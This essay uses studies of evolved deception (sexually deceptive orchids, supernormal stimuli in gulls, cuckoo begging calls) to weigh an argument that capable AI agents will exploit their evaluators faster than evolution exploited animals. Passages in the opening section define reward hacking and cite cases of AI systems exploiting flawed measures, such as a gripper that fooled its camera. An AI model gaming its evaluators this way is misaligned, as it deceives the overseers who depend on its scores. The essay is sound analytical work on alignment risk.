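# What evolved deception in nature implies for stronger optimizers

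## The argument and its terms

Many kinds of plants and animals have mimics, lures or exaggerated displays that fool animals. Natural selection produced all of these without foresight, which suggests that a capable AI agent, which can look ahead, might arrive much faster at ways of fooling the people and programs that judge its work. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what "fooling", "capable" and "faster" mean. One well-studied orchid is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

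Males of a thynnine wasp, *Neozeleboria cryptoides*, pollinate the Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* by trying to mate with its flowers. Female thynnine wasps spend most of their lives underground, according to *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps*. To mate, a female perches on low vegetation and releases a sex pheromone. Patrolling males find her rapidly, and the successful one picks her up in flight. A male therefore has to decide quickly, and he relies on scent at long range. *Evidence for the Involvement of Fatty Acid Biosynthesis and Degradation* reports that the orchid attracts him with the compound chiloglottone 1. In the field experiments reported in *How an orchid harms its pollinator* (Wong and Schiestl, 2002), males could not tell the orchids' chemical cues from those of females.

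The flower also exaggerates the female's traits. Schiestl (2004), in *Floral evolution and pollinator mate choice in a sexually deceptive orchid*, offered males pairs of dummy females. Males preferred a medium-sized dummy to a small one when both carried the same amount of synthetic pheromone, and preferred the dummy with more pheromone when both were the same size. The flowers fit these preferences, since the part that resembles a female's body is longer and broader than a real female, and a flower produces on average ten times as much "pheromone" as she does.

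In this case the male wasp is the *evaluator*, this report's term for anything whose judgement decides whether a candidate succeeds. (Biologists call an animal that perceives a signal and responds to it a *receiver*.) His response evolved to detect a female of his own species. The flower is an *exploit*, an input that the evaluator scores highly although it lacks what the evaluator is there to detect. It works partly by *mimicry*, an evolved resemblance that makes a receiver respond as if to the thing resembled, and partly as a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for. A *sensory trap* is a signal, such as a courtship display that resembles food, that triggers a response which evolved in another context.

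Some odd-looking successes are real solutions rather than exploits. *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms*, an online post, describes an evolved program that passed its test with what looked like too few rules to do the task. The experimenters suspected a bug in their scoring and ran the program on every possible case. The scoring was correct, and the program solved every case by using the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules.

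Flowers varied, the ones that attracted more male wasps set more seed, and their traits spread. No plant had to represent what a wasp looks for. This is an example of *selection*, which here means search that produces variants, tests them and keeps the better ones, without predicting which will succeed. *Planning* is search that uses a model of the world to predict which option will succeed before trying it.

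Chemists who study these orchids do some of both. Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025), in *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, studied a different orchid, *Cryptostylis ovata*, and its pollinator, the orchid dupe wasp. They already knew of one compound that drew males close without inducing them to mate. To find what was missing, they cut flowers into sections, compared the chemistry of the sections that attracted most wasps with that of the other sections and of female wasps, and narrowed the candidates to two waxy hydrocarbons. They then synthesised both and put the blend on 3D-printed plastic flowers. The first compound alone had produced 21 approaches, one landing and no attempted copulation in 12 trials. A strong blend of all three produced 45 approaches and a further 33 landings in 18 trials, and about a quarter of the landings led to attempted copulation.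 The chemists had used a model of the chemistry to rule out most candidates before testing any on wasps. But they still found the dose by trial, and they were copying a flower that selection had already made, so the case is little evidence of how quickly a planner would find such a blend without one to copy.

### The premises

The argument from evolved deception to AI can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

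1. Evolution searches without foresight.
2. It has nevertheless found many exploits of animal evaluators.
3. Whatever a weak searcher finds, a stronger one finds sooner.
4. The evaluators of AI systems, human and artificial, are flawed in relevantly similar ways.

Therefore, capable AI agents will find exploits of their evaluators faster than evolution found exploits of animals.

This is a reconstruction. Several writers have argued for parts of it, but none of those discussed below puts the parts together.

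The premise about stronger searchers needs the most care because it leads to exploits only under certain conditions. A *stronger optimizer* is a searcher that reaches higher scores on the same evaluator in the same number of trials. Write s(x) for the score the evaluator gives a candidate x, and q(x) for the quality it is supposed to detect. An exploit is a candidate with high s and low q. Since a stronger optimizer is defined only by s, it delivers better work if the best-scoring candidates within reach also have high q. The premise yields exploits only where they are among the highest scorers or are easier to find than candidates with both high s and high q. A searcher's *reachable set* is the set of candidates it can produce within its budget and physical limits, and a stronger searcher need not have a larger one. For example, a program that outputs only text cannot produce a flower that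 deceives pollinators, as some orchids do, however strong an optimizer it is.

The AI evaluators in the premise include human raters, who score the answers of AI systems, reward models, which are programs that predict such ratings and score answers at scale, and test suites, which check whether code runs correctly. *Reward hacking* is the usual term for raising an AI system's measured score by exploiting errors in the measure instead of doing the task. Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* lists such cases, including a gripper whose human teachers meant to train it to grasp a ball but accidentally trained it to exploit the camera. These evaluators undoubtedly have flaws, but the word "similar" in the premise is open to doubt, because a wasp's flaws are evidence about a reward model's only if the two have something in common.

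### Four conclusions

Even people who accept the premises can mean quite different things by the conclusion. The weakest reading is that exploits exist. A stronger reading is that search can reach them, and a still stronger one is that a better searcher reaches them sooner. The strongest is that the exploits a better searcher reaches do more harm. People often take evidence for a weak reading as evidence for a strong one.

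One example is enough to show that an exploit exists, however it was found. Showing that search can find exploits requires an example that a search process found, and the orchid is one. The orchid is not evidence that stronger searchers find exploits sooner, and more orchids would not help, because natural selection is the searcher in every case. Testing that claim requires running two searchers of different strength against the same evaluator and counting the trials each one needs.

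Harm is a separate matter because it depends on what the evaluator's response controls. Some evidence from nature suggests that more effective deception can harm the receiver more. Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein (2008), in *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation*, found that wasps pollinating *Cryptostylis* orchids frequently ejaculate and waste sperm, and that the orchid species that provoke ejaculation have the highest pollination success. But the study compares plant species and does not vary the strength of the search. Gaskett and her co-authors also note that the damage is limited because unmated females of these wasps can still produce sons.

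### Where the argument comes from

The best-known text is *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Its main example is a candy bar, which contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved. Taste once tracked healthy food reasonably well. The candy bar matches the taste buds better than any ancestral food did, and Yudkowsky describes it in machine-learning terms as a point that "wasn't in the training dataset". He treats retouched photographs of models and highly absorbing video games in the same way.

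The searcher in his essay is the market. He suggests that a company that makes its game 5 per cent more addictive may take half of a competitor's customers, though the figures are illustrative and he gives no data for them. Players who lose their jobs can no longer pay the subscription, which could limit how addictive games become, but he doubts that this limit will hold while companies compete. Sellers have no equally strong incentive to make food as healthy as it is tasty, so the pressure to optimize continues after the product has begun to hurt the buyer. This is a fairly good argument about harm as well as existence, because he identifies that more optimization makes things worse when nothing in the seller's reward depends on the buyer's health.

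The essay does not mention AI. Yudkowsky also does not compare searchers, although companies clearly plan as well as select. One reader replied under the essay that he had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he suspected he would become addicted, and that games which are too addictive may lose customers like him. People can sometimes anticipate their own weaknesses and stay away. *I Am a Fake Loop* (Hendlin, 2018) makes an academic case similar to Yudkowsky's, linking advertising to biological mimicry and describing a human environment full of signs that capture people's agency.

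Later definitions differ on whether a superstimulus must be harmful. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Superstimuli* restricts the word to modern inventions that satisfy desires better than anything ancestral could and that harm survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. *The age of superstimuli* (2018), a blog post, requires only a large effect on thought or behaviour, usually from a much-amplified version of something people evolved to respond to. It is better to leave harm out of the definition, because including it would make the strongest of the four conclusions partly true by definition. The Forum's entry does offer a link to AI, since it lists Wei Dai's post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* under the same tag.

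### Illusions and adversarial examples

The other line of thought starts from machine vision. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err, typically a slightly altered photograph. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares such images with the perceptual illusions that fool people, and gives three reasons to think the similarity is more than superficial. First, one explanation of adversarial examples is that they fall outside the range of natural inputs, and illusions likewise present unnatural inputs to mechanisms that normally make perception more accurate. Second, both kinds of error help researchers work out how the system functions inside. Third, some images that fool models also fool people who see them only briefly.

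The evidence for that last point comes from Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs to fool ten image classifiers at once, after adding to each classifier a layer that imitates the blurring of the human retina. They then showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, some images carried the same alteration upside down, which degrades a picture about as much without pushing it towards the wrong class. To test whether the alteration could steer people's choices as well as make them less accurate, they also showed images for which neither label was correct, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". The researchers concluded that the images influenced people's classifications, and described the effect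 as a new class of illusions shared by computer models and the human brain.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that it is a mistake to call illusions, ambiguous pictures or merely difficult pictures adversarial, because doing so hides a real difference between networks and human vision. Under the strict definition they use, if a classifier f correctly labels an image i as l, an adversarial version is i + δ, where f(i + δ) ≠ l and the size of δ is below a small bound ε. Changing each pixel by at most 1 per cent of the intensity range can make a standard network label a picture of bananas as a crocodile. They conjecture that no such change could make a person see a crocodile.

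The two positions are closer than they sound. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of 32 on a scale of 255, about an eighth of the range. They chose a large value to improve the chance that the images would work on people, who could notice changes that large on the screen. An effect that depends on such large changes and a brief glimpse does not refute the crocodile conjecture. Wichmann and Geirhos concede that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown, because the usual methods for finding adversarial examples do not work on people. Human responses are noisy, depend on what came before, and provide no gradient (the information about which small change would raise the error most). The difficulty of the search may therefore partly explain why no examples are known, though Wichmann and Geirhos think it exceedingly unlikely that proper examples exist.

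This dispute matters less to the argument about AI than one might expect, because an exploit does not have to be a tiny change to something genuine. An orchid that fools a wasp, for example, is not a slightly altered wasp. Wichmann and Geirhos do weaken the inference from animal evaluators to artificial ones, because networks may fail for reasons of their own. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives one possible reason, tracing adversarial examples at least partly to the way networks represent more features than they have neurons, so that features interfere with one another. A wasp that is fooled because it relies on one scent fails for a different reason. However, the same paper reports that adversarial examples exist across essentially all neural networks. If artificial evaluators are exploitable anyway, the argument does not need evidence from wasps to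 establish this.

### Four disanalogies

There are four obvious places where evolution and AI development differ, and they do not all push in the same direction.

- **Evaluators that evolve back.** Deceived animals can change in response, through *coevolution* (sender and receiver each evolving in response to the other) or by learning, as the male wasps do when they come to avoid areas with orchids, while a reward model stays as it is until someone retrains it.
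- **Limits on bodies.** An organism has to grow its signals as part of its *phenotype*, the body and behaviour that develop from its genes and environment, whereas an AI system that produces text or code can vary its output cheaply.
- **Long timescales.** Natural selection has had an enormous number of generations to work with, so a long list of evolved exploits may reflect the time available more than the ease of finding them.
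- **Selection and planning.** An agent that plans can skip many failed trials if its model of the evaluator is accurate, and can waste its effort if the model is wrong, a risk that selection does not run because it tests every variant on the real evaluator.

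## Experiments with artificial stimuli on animals

An experimenter can find out what an animal's judgement depends on by building a dummy, changing one feature at a time, and counting the responses to each version. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman altered one feature of a standard model of a parent's head, such as the shape of the bill, and counted a chick's pecks for one minute. A version that draws more responses than the natural object is called a supernormal stimulus.

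The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen did much to establish the method. His *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) reviewed cases in which animals responded to only a few features of what they saw. Male sticklebacks attacked crude models with red bellies and mostly ignored accurate models without red. Robins attacked a tuft of red feathers but left alone a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Nestling thrushes, which gape towards a parent's head, judged the size of a dummy's head relative to its body. They favoured a 1-centimetre head over a 3-centimetre one when the body was 4 centimetres across, but favoured the larger head when the body was 8 centimetres across.

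Tinbergen also warned that dummies can mislead careless experimenters. The effects of separate features add together, so an animal may respond to a dummy that lacks an important feature. A highly motivated animal may respond to almost anything; a captive robin, for example, mated with a dead companion. A strong response to a dummy therefore means little unless the same animals also face the real thing, or a good copy of it, under the same conditions.

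### Gull chicks and the red rod

An adult herring gull has a red patch on its yellow bill. When a hungry chick pecks at the patch, the parent regurgitates food. In an early test that Tinbergen describes, two chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed head with the red patch and 26 times at one whose patch the experimenter had painted yellow. Tinbergen then ran his own experiment with patches of several colours, and textbooks often cite this experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

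Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited* that the chicks in Tinbergen's original data pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He attributed this to a flaw in his procedure, which was that he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he later adjusted his figures. He also came to describe an experiment in which the models were shown equally often, though he had never carried it out. A historical paper by ten Cate, whose abstract Machteld (2013) copied to a blog, traces how Tinbergen's later accounts moved further and further from the original data.

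Ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions with replicas of the original models. Chicks favoured the red patch when they saw every model equally often, but not when they saw red more often. The other models kept the same ranking. Tinbergen's guess was therefore about right, although he had not done the work to support it. Extra exposure alone moved the red patch out of first place, which suggests that a chick's response to an attractive stimulus can fade quickly.

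The more famous result came from Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck in 1950. Of all the objects they showed to newly hatched gull chicks, a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip drew the most pecks, though it looked very little like a gull. They did not test the difference statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009) did, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, using a closely related species on an island off Wales. She gave 31 incubator-hatched chicks 30 seconds with each of three objects. The rod drew 21.7 pecks on average, a flat card model of an adult's head in profile drew 17.1, and a card model of the head seen from below drew 16.2. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that the rod works because it resembles the bill as a chick crouching underneath would see it. Ross-Smith tested that idea with the model of the head seen from below, which did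 no better than the profile.

To find out which features mattered, Ross-Smith added them to the card head one at a time and tested 22 more chicks. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks. A bill of twice the length drew 11.1, and a bill as thin as the rod drew 10.5. A red bill drew 13.9, three white stripes drew 17.1, and the rod itself drew 20.9. Only the stripes had a statistically significant effect on their own. The four gains add up to 10.95 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.5. Tinbergen had described this kind of addition.

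However, the size of the supernormal effect depends heavily on the comparison, and a red stick does not beat a parent's bill in every test session. In a further experiment, Ross-Smith gave another 22 chicks models that each carried three of the four features. The rod drew 22.0 pecks, but the plain card head now drew 20.1, and the difference was no longer significant. She suggests that seeing so many attractive models raised the chicks' general level of pecking. Across her three experiments, the response to the rod barely changed, while the response to the same plain head nearly doubled.

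It is also unclear what the chicks take the rod to be. Ross-Smith cites earlier work in which chicks called when they saw models of heads but were nearly silent with rods, even while pecking at them hard. She thinks the chicks may treat the rod as food, since young gulls eat worms and other soft prey that can be thin, reddish and ringed. If so, the rod is closer to a sensory trap than to an exaggerated bill, and should be compared with a worm. She could not rule out that the preference is instead an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

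### Eggs, wings and tails

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, used the same approach on adult gulls. According to the University of Groningen, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs, made others of glass, and added square and giant ones. He and his students replaced real eggs with these in a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Shape and size mattered most. No bird tried to roll a flat egg back into the nest, and square eggs were unpopular. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese among the birds that respond supernormally to eggs of particular sizes or colours.

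The findings on egg colour are mixed. According to the university's account, the gulls took little notice of colour, and Tinbergen had earlier found blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally effective. In other retrieval tests, herring gulls preferred green dummies to brown ones, although brown is closer to the most common natural colour. All the accounts report that red eggs do badly. Tinbergen watched a gull repeatedly begin to sit on a red wooden egg of the right size and shape, then break off to peck at it. The shape prompted the gull to sit, but the colour prompted it to attack. A dummy that an animal judges favourably on one feature may therefore fail because another feature triggers a conflicting response.

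In the 1950s, Magnus studied male silver-washed fritillaries, butterflies that recognise a female partly by the flashing pattern of her beating wings. The males responded more strongly when he presented the pattern at a higher frequency than a female's wings can produce. He had exaggerated an existing feature without adding a new one.

Andersson's 1982 experiment on long-tailed widowbirds is a much stronger test than a few pecks at a piece of card, because it measured where free-living females chose to nest. Males of this African species grow very long tails in the breeding season. Andersson cut the tail feathers of some males and glued the pieces onto others, so that some had shortened tails and others had tails longer than natural ones. As controls, he left some males alone and cut and reglued the tails of others without changing their length. He then counted the new nests in each male's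 territory, and the males with lengthened tails gained the most.

### Preferences for traits the species lacks

In some experiments, females preferred a feature that does not occur in their species. Male swordtails have a sword, a long extension of the tail fin, but males of the related platyfish do not. Basolo attached artificial swords to male platyfish in 1990 and found that females preferred the males with swords. Burley and Symanski put white feather crests on male zebra finches and long-tailed finches, which have no crests, and females of both species preferred the crested males. Ross-Smith cites similar results for two other species. Female least auklets, which are small seabirds, prefer males with crests like those of related species, and females of the frog *Physalaemus coloradorum* prefer calls with an extra ending that their own males never add.

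These preferences may be older than the traits they favour, but a trait's absence alone is weak evidence of this. If a species once had crests and lost them, its females might have kept a preference from that time. Biologists therefore check whether related species have the trait. About forty other species in the frog's group also lack the extra ending, which makes it more likely that the preference came first and that a single species later evolved a call to fit it.

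The white stripes on the red rod were its most effective feature for gull chicks, but no gull has a bill with stripes like those, a point that Ross-Smith discusses and accounts of the rod tend to miss. Gulls seem capable of evolving such stripes, since the razorbill, a distant relative, has a white stripe on its bill. Chicks of gull species without a red patch also respond supernormally to rods, so the underlying preference probably predates the patch. Ross-Smith suggests that gulls never evolved the stripes because overexcited chicks would waste energy and be slower to turn from the bill to the food.

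### Why preferences overshoot

One explanation is *peak shift*, an effect found in experiments on learning. An animal rewarded for responding to stimulus A, but not for responding to a similar stimulus B, will often respond most to a stimulus beyond A, on the side away from B. Hanson demonstrated this in 1959 with pigeons and coloured light.

A simple model of why this happens treats each lesson as spreading to similar stimuli. Imagine a bird that finds food behind a 50-millimetre marker and none behind a 40-millimetre one. Reward creates a tendency to respond, E, which is strongest at 50 millimetres, and lack of reward creates a weaker tendency to hold back, I, which is strongest at 40. For a marker of length x, let

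E(x) = 100 · exp(−(x − 50)² / 200)

I(x) = 60 · exp(−(x − 40)² / 200)

and let the bird's response be E(x) − I(x). The numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

| Marker length (mm) | Tendency to respond, E | Tendency to hold back, I | Response, E − I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 45 | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 50 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 55 | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 60 | 61 | 8 | 53 |
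| 70 | 14 | 1 | 13 |

The bird responds more to a 55-millimetre marker, which it has never seen, than to the 50-millimetre one that brought food. Moving from 50 to 55 millimetres lowers E by 12 points but lowers I by 17. The response peaks at about 53.5 millimetres and then falls, and the bird responds much less to a 70-millimetre marker than to the one it trained on. So peak shift predicts a modest overshoot, and doesn't support the idea that a more extreme stimulus always draws a stronger response.

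Peak shift from learning cannot explain all the results above. Ross-Smith's chicks had hatched in an incubator and never met a parent, so they had no experience of parents to generalise from. She also notes that peak shift can exaggerate an existing trait but cannot explain a preference for a new one. Some researchers treat learned and inborn overshoot as two ends of a continuum, which makes sense because selection over many generations can have the same effect as training.

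The argument from asymmetric selection makes this more precise. Suppose that females of a species have tails 50 millimetres long, that a similar species has tails of 40, and that nothing in the area has a tail of 60. A male that confuses the two species loses matings, so selection favours males that respond weakly to short tails. The rule "the longer the better" works for every tail he meets. It would mislead him only with a 60-millimetre tail, which he never encounters, so selection does not correct it. The preference appears only when someone builds a dummy with a longer tail. Nothing in this explanation is specific to animals, so it bears directly on the premise that the evaluators of AI systems have similar flaws. Any evaluator shaped by a limited range of cases could make errors outside that range, though the direction of the errors would depend on which cases it had met.

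In 1993, Enquist and Arak evolved small neural networks to act as artificial receivers, distinguishing simple patterns that represented long-tailed males from patterns that represented other things. They then tested the networks on new patterns, and some exaggerated ones drew stronger responses than the originals. Ross-Smith summarises this line of work as showing that such biases can push a signal towards supernormal forms without the exaggeration serving any adaptive purpose. Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that networks this simple are a poor guide to real nervous systems. Their objection is serious if the networks are supposed to explain widowbirds, but it has less force against the narrower point that an evaluator can acquire such a bias without anyone building it in, because a small network is a good example of that. Ross-Smith also cites later studies of chickens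 that produced similar findings.

### Judgements that resist exaggeration

Animals do not always respond most to the larger or louder stimulus. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the red rod from 1 to 12 millimetres, pecking peaked at about 3 to 4.5 millimetres and declined for thinner and thicker rods. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* reports that 35 of 46 newly hatched chicks first approached the larger of two stimuli. In a second experiment, however, 24 approached the smaller stimuli first and 16 the larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

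An exaggerated signal that overstimulates one receiver may put off another. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes a playback experiment on barn swallows, which cuckoos only occasionally use as hosts. The researchers expected the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to make the parents bring more food. Male swallows brought less food instead, and so did females when the calls came from cuckoos raised by a more usual host.

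The most careful negative result concerns people. *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements* (Bateson, Tovée and colleagues, 2014) starts from a familiar illusion in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. If this also happens with bodies, a woman could look thinner by standing next to heavier women. People in such studies tend to rate thinner women, within the range studied, as more attractive, so she might gain in attractiveness without giving anything up.

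Sixty students saw pictures containing two groups of three women. The middle woman in each group was of medium build, with thinner neighbours in one group and heavier neighbours in the other. In one set of trials the students chose which of the two middle women looked fatter, and in another they chose the more attractive. They more often judged a woman to be thinner when her neighbours were heavier, but the illusion had no detectable effect on judgements of attractiveness. A second experiment, in which 96 students each made only one kind of judgement, gave the same pattern.

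Bateson and colleagues have good evidence that the illusion was not too weak to affect attractiveness. The middle women differed from one another by at most 3 per cent in body mass index (weight relative to height), yet these differences influenced attractiveness judgements. Earlier work puts the illusion's effect on apparent size at around 6 per cent. The students also didn't simply ignore the neighbours when judging attractiveness, because eye-tracking found no difference in how much they looked at the neighbours.

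Bateson and colleagues infer that receivers can assess signals in ways that suppress illusions, and that natural selection should favour this where mistakes are harmful. They suggest that judging attractiveness may lead people to consider each woman as an individual instead of as part of a group. It may also draw on the visual processes that guide action, which the circle illusion seems not to fool, since people who misjudge a circle's size still open their fingers to the right width when they reach for it. The experiment does not test either mechanism, and it cannot show that selection produced the resistance. It also altered the women's surroundings and never exaggerated the women themselves, so it is not evidence against supernormal stimuli of the kind that fooled gulls. Bateson and colleagues acknowledge that male guppies apparently benefit from having drab neighbours. The result is still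 evidence against the idea that a receiver has one fixed set of weaknesses, because the same people looking at the same pictures were susceptible to the illusion when answering one question but not another.

### Experimenters as searchers

The positive results support the conclusion that evolution left exploits unused, so a list of the exploits found in nature will understate how many exist. People with a hypothesis about what an animal responds to built something more effective than the natural object after trying only a few designs. Gulls' bills have varied over countless generations, but gulls have not evolved the white stripes that increased pecking by about 64 per cent in Ross-Smith's test.

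The experimenters' search differed from natural selection in its goal, materials and starting point, so their success doesn't show that they were better searchers. They were trying to maximize pecks, whereas selection on a gull's bill favours parents whose young survive, and the bill that draws the most pecks may not be the one that raises the most chicks. Experimenters could also use card, glue and red paint to make many designs that no bird could grow. They began with a natural stimulus that already worked, and dummies that failed are less likely to have become famous. A proper comparison would give different search methods the same materials and the same measure of success, as some later experiments do when they optimize images to activate neurons.

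Most dummy experiments are also too short to show how long the advantage would last. Ross-Smith's chicks were at most about two days old and had half a minute with each model. The rod's advantage grew with age over that period, but in her first experiment chicks pecked less at whichever object came third. In other tests, with chicks that had spent some time in the nest, heavier and presumably older birds were less drawn to flat cards and more drawn to realistic heads. A wild chick that kept pecking at a stick would get no food from it and might soon learn to stop, or it might miss a meal it needed. Counting pecks does not show which would happen. Andersson's widowbirds did act on their preference in the wild, but the number of nests in a male's territory does not show whether the females who chose the longest tails raised fewer young.

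## The natural record of evolved exploits

The second premise of the argument is that natural selection has produced many exploits of animal evaluators without an experimenter. In a few cases, biologists have measured enough to identify the rule the deceiver exploits, how often the deception works and how much it harms the victim.

### Orchids that smell better than bees

Males of the solitary bee *Colletes cunicularius* pollinate the European orchid *Ophrys exaltata* while trying to mate with its flowers. They follow a simple rule, which is to approach a source of female scent and attempt copulation. To find out which parts of the scent a male can detect, Mant, Brändli and colleagues (2005) separated an extract of the female's body surface into its components and recorded the electrical response of a male's antenna to each. Twenty-two compounds produced a response.

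Science News' *Better than a local lady* (2008) describes a study by Nicolas Vereecken and Florian Schiestl of 15 populations across Western Europe. Male bees preferred the scent of females from elsewhere to that of local females, and preferred the orchid's scent to that of any female. The orchid's scent has different proportions of the three main components from the local females' scent, although one might expect selection to bring the two closer together. When the researchers mixed the components of the bees' own pheromone in the orchid's proportions, males found the blend highly attractive, so the unfamiliar proportions seem to account for much of the orchid's advantage. A preference for unfamiliar females may help bees avoid inbreeding. If so, the orchid exploits a preference that benefits males when they meet real bees.

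Other species of *Ophrys* match or outdo the female insects they mimic. The mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, makes the same attractants as the females of its wasp pollinator but in larger amounts, and the science journalist Susan Milius reports that males prefer the stronger scent. The review *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination* reports that *Ophrys sphegodes* and the females of its pollinator share 16 compounds that a male's antennae detect. It rejects an earlier suggestion that these flowers offer only second-rate attractants.

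Insects can prefer a flower in a choice test and still move little of its pollen. *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* describes an earlier experiment in which Weinstein and colleagues found that, on average, 33 per cent of the wasps that landed on the tongue orchid *Cryptostylis ovata* went on to attempt copulation. Another Australian orchid, *Caladenia robinsonii*, releases its attractant from the tips of its sepals. *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour* reports that 57 per cent of landing wasps tried to mate with those tips, but only 27 per cent tried to feed at the base of the flower's lip, which is the behaviour that transfers pollen. *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* notes that males also tend to lose interest in visiting more flowers after a few minutes. According to *Morphological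 Continua Make Poor Species*, sexual deception achieves considerably less pollination than a false promise of nectar, and far less than real nectar.

Orchids that look like food sources but offer no food exploit a different rule, which is to visit flowers that resemble those that provided food before. The donkey orchid *Diuris brumalis* resembles the pea flowers that its bees feed on. The bees spend less than two seconds on a pea flower and behave identically on the orchid, according to *Mimicking orchids lure bees from afar with exaggerated ultraviolet signals*. The orchid's outer petals are larger than the pea's and give a stronger ultraviolet signal. Researchers coated some flowers with a sunblock that removed the signal, and by the end of the season the untreated flowers had done better. When Daniela Scaccabarozzi and Nina Sletvold removed or covered the false anthers of sun orchids,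 which resemble the pollen-bearing parts of other plants, fruit production fell by up to 71 per cent, according to Advanced Science News' *Sun orchids successfully trick bees with false anthers*. These two experiments are better evidence than a choice test because they remove the deceptive feature in the wild and measure how much worse the plant does without it.

Many orchids cheat their pollinators, which is puzzling if cheating brings fewer visits. *When it pays to cheat* describes an experiment on a lady's slipper orchid in which adding nectar changed neither the total pollen received nor the number of fruits. It suggests that deceit persists because it improves the quality of the offspring. A bee that finds nothing leaves sooner, so it carries less pollen between flowers on the same plant. An orchid may therefore do best with a moderately effective exploit rather than the one that attracts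 bees most strongly.

Deception harms some insects more than others. A bee that inspects an empty flower for two seconds loses very little. Wasps that waste sperm on tongue orchids may lose more. Brunton Martin, O'Hanlon and Gaskett point out in *Orchid sexual deceit affects pollinator sperm transfer* that a male's sperm supply can be limited and can affect how many offspring he has in his lifetime. Vereecken and Schiestl thought the deception of *Colletes* males was unlikely to drive any change in the females, because males outnumber them and each female probably mates only once.

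### One chick that calls like a brood

Soon after hatching, a common cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs or young out of the nest. Reed warbler parents then feed the single cuckoo as fast as they would feed four chicks of their own.

Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, first tested whether size explains how much reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick. They replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo, and the parents fed it at about the rate for one reed warbler chick. The cuckoo's calls are a better explanation. One reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a blackbird or thrush chick about once, a whole reed warbler brood 3.6 times and a lone cuckoo 5.6 times. When they played the calls of either a cuckoo or a reed warbler brood from a loudspeaker beside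 the blackbird or thrush chick, the parents fed it at the rate for a cuckoo. As a control, they played the calls of a single reed warbler chick at ordinary nests. This made no difference, so the parents were responding to the rate of calling, not just to extra noise.

The parents roughly follow a rule of bringing more food when they see more open mouths and hear more calling. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, explain that the cuckoo exploits this rule by calling faster, which makes up for showing one mouth instead of four. Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, also mimics extra mouths by displaying a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing as it begs. The patches are about the colour of the inside of its mouth. Parents sometimes tried to push food into a wing, and Tanaka and Ueda reported in 2005 that hosts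 brought less food after the researchers had darkened the patches.

The cuckoo chick's begging call does not depend on closely copying one host. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the calls of four host species with those of the cuckoo lineages that specialise in them, and found that the structure of the notes varied between the hosts but not between the cuckoos. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* cites playbacks in which cuckoo calls also increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, and calls of the parasitic shiny cowbird increased feeding by great tits, which it does not parasitise. This response is evidently widespread but not universal, since the same paper's experiment found the opposite effect in barn swallows.

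Host parents lose their whole brood and then feed the cuckoo chick for 17 to 20 days, when their own young would have left the nest after 11 to 14. The begging call causes only part of this harm, because the chick has already destroyed the brood by the time it calls like four chicks.

Although rapid calling works well, the hosts' own chicks do not do it. A host chick that called faster would make all the extra effort itself but share the extra food with its siblings. It also shares genes with those siblings and with the parents it would be overworking, whereas a cuckoo is alone in the nest and related to none of them. Many senders may therefore be able to produce an input that would fool the evaluator, even though only a few would benefit from it, so the exploits in use are a poor guide to how many are available.

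### Predators and parasites that look harmless

In aggressive mimicry, a predator or parasite resembles something its victim has no reason to avoid. Hamlets, small predatory fish of Caribbean reefs, are a proposed example. Several of their colour forms look like harmless species to human divers, and the hypothesis is that their prey flee only from fish that look dangerous.

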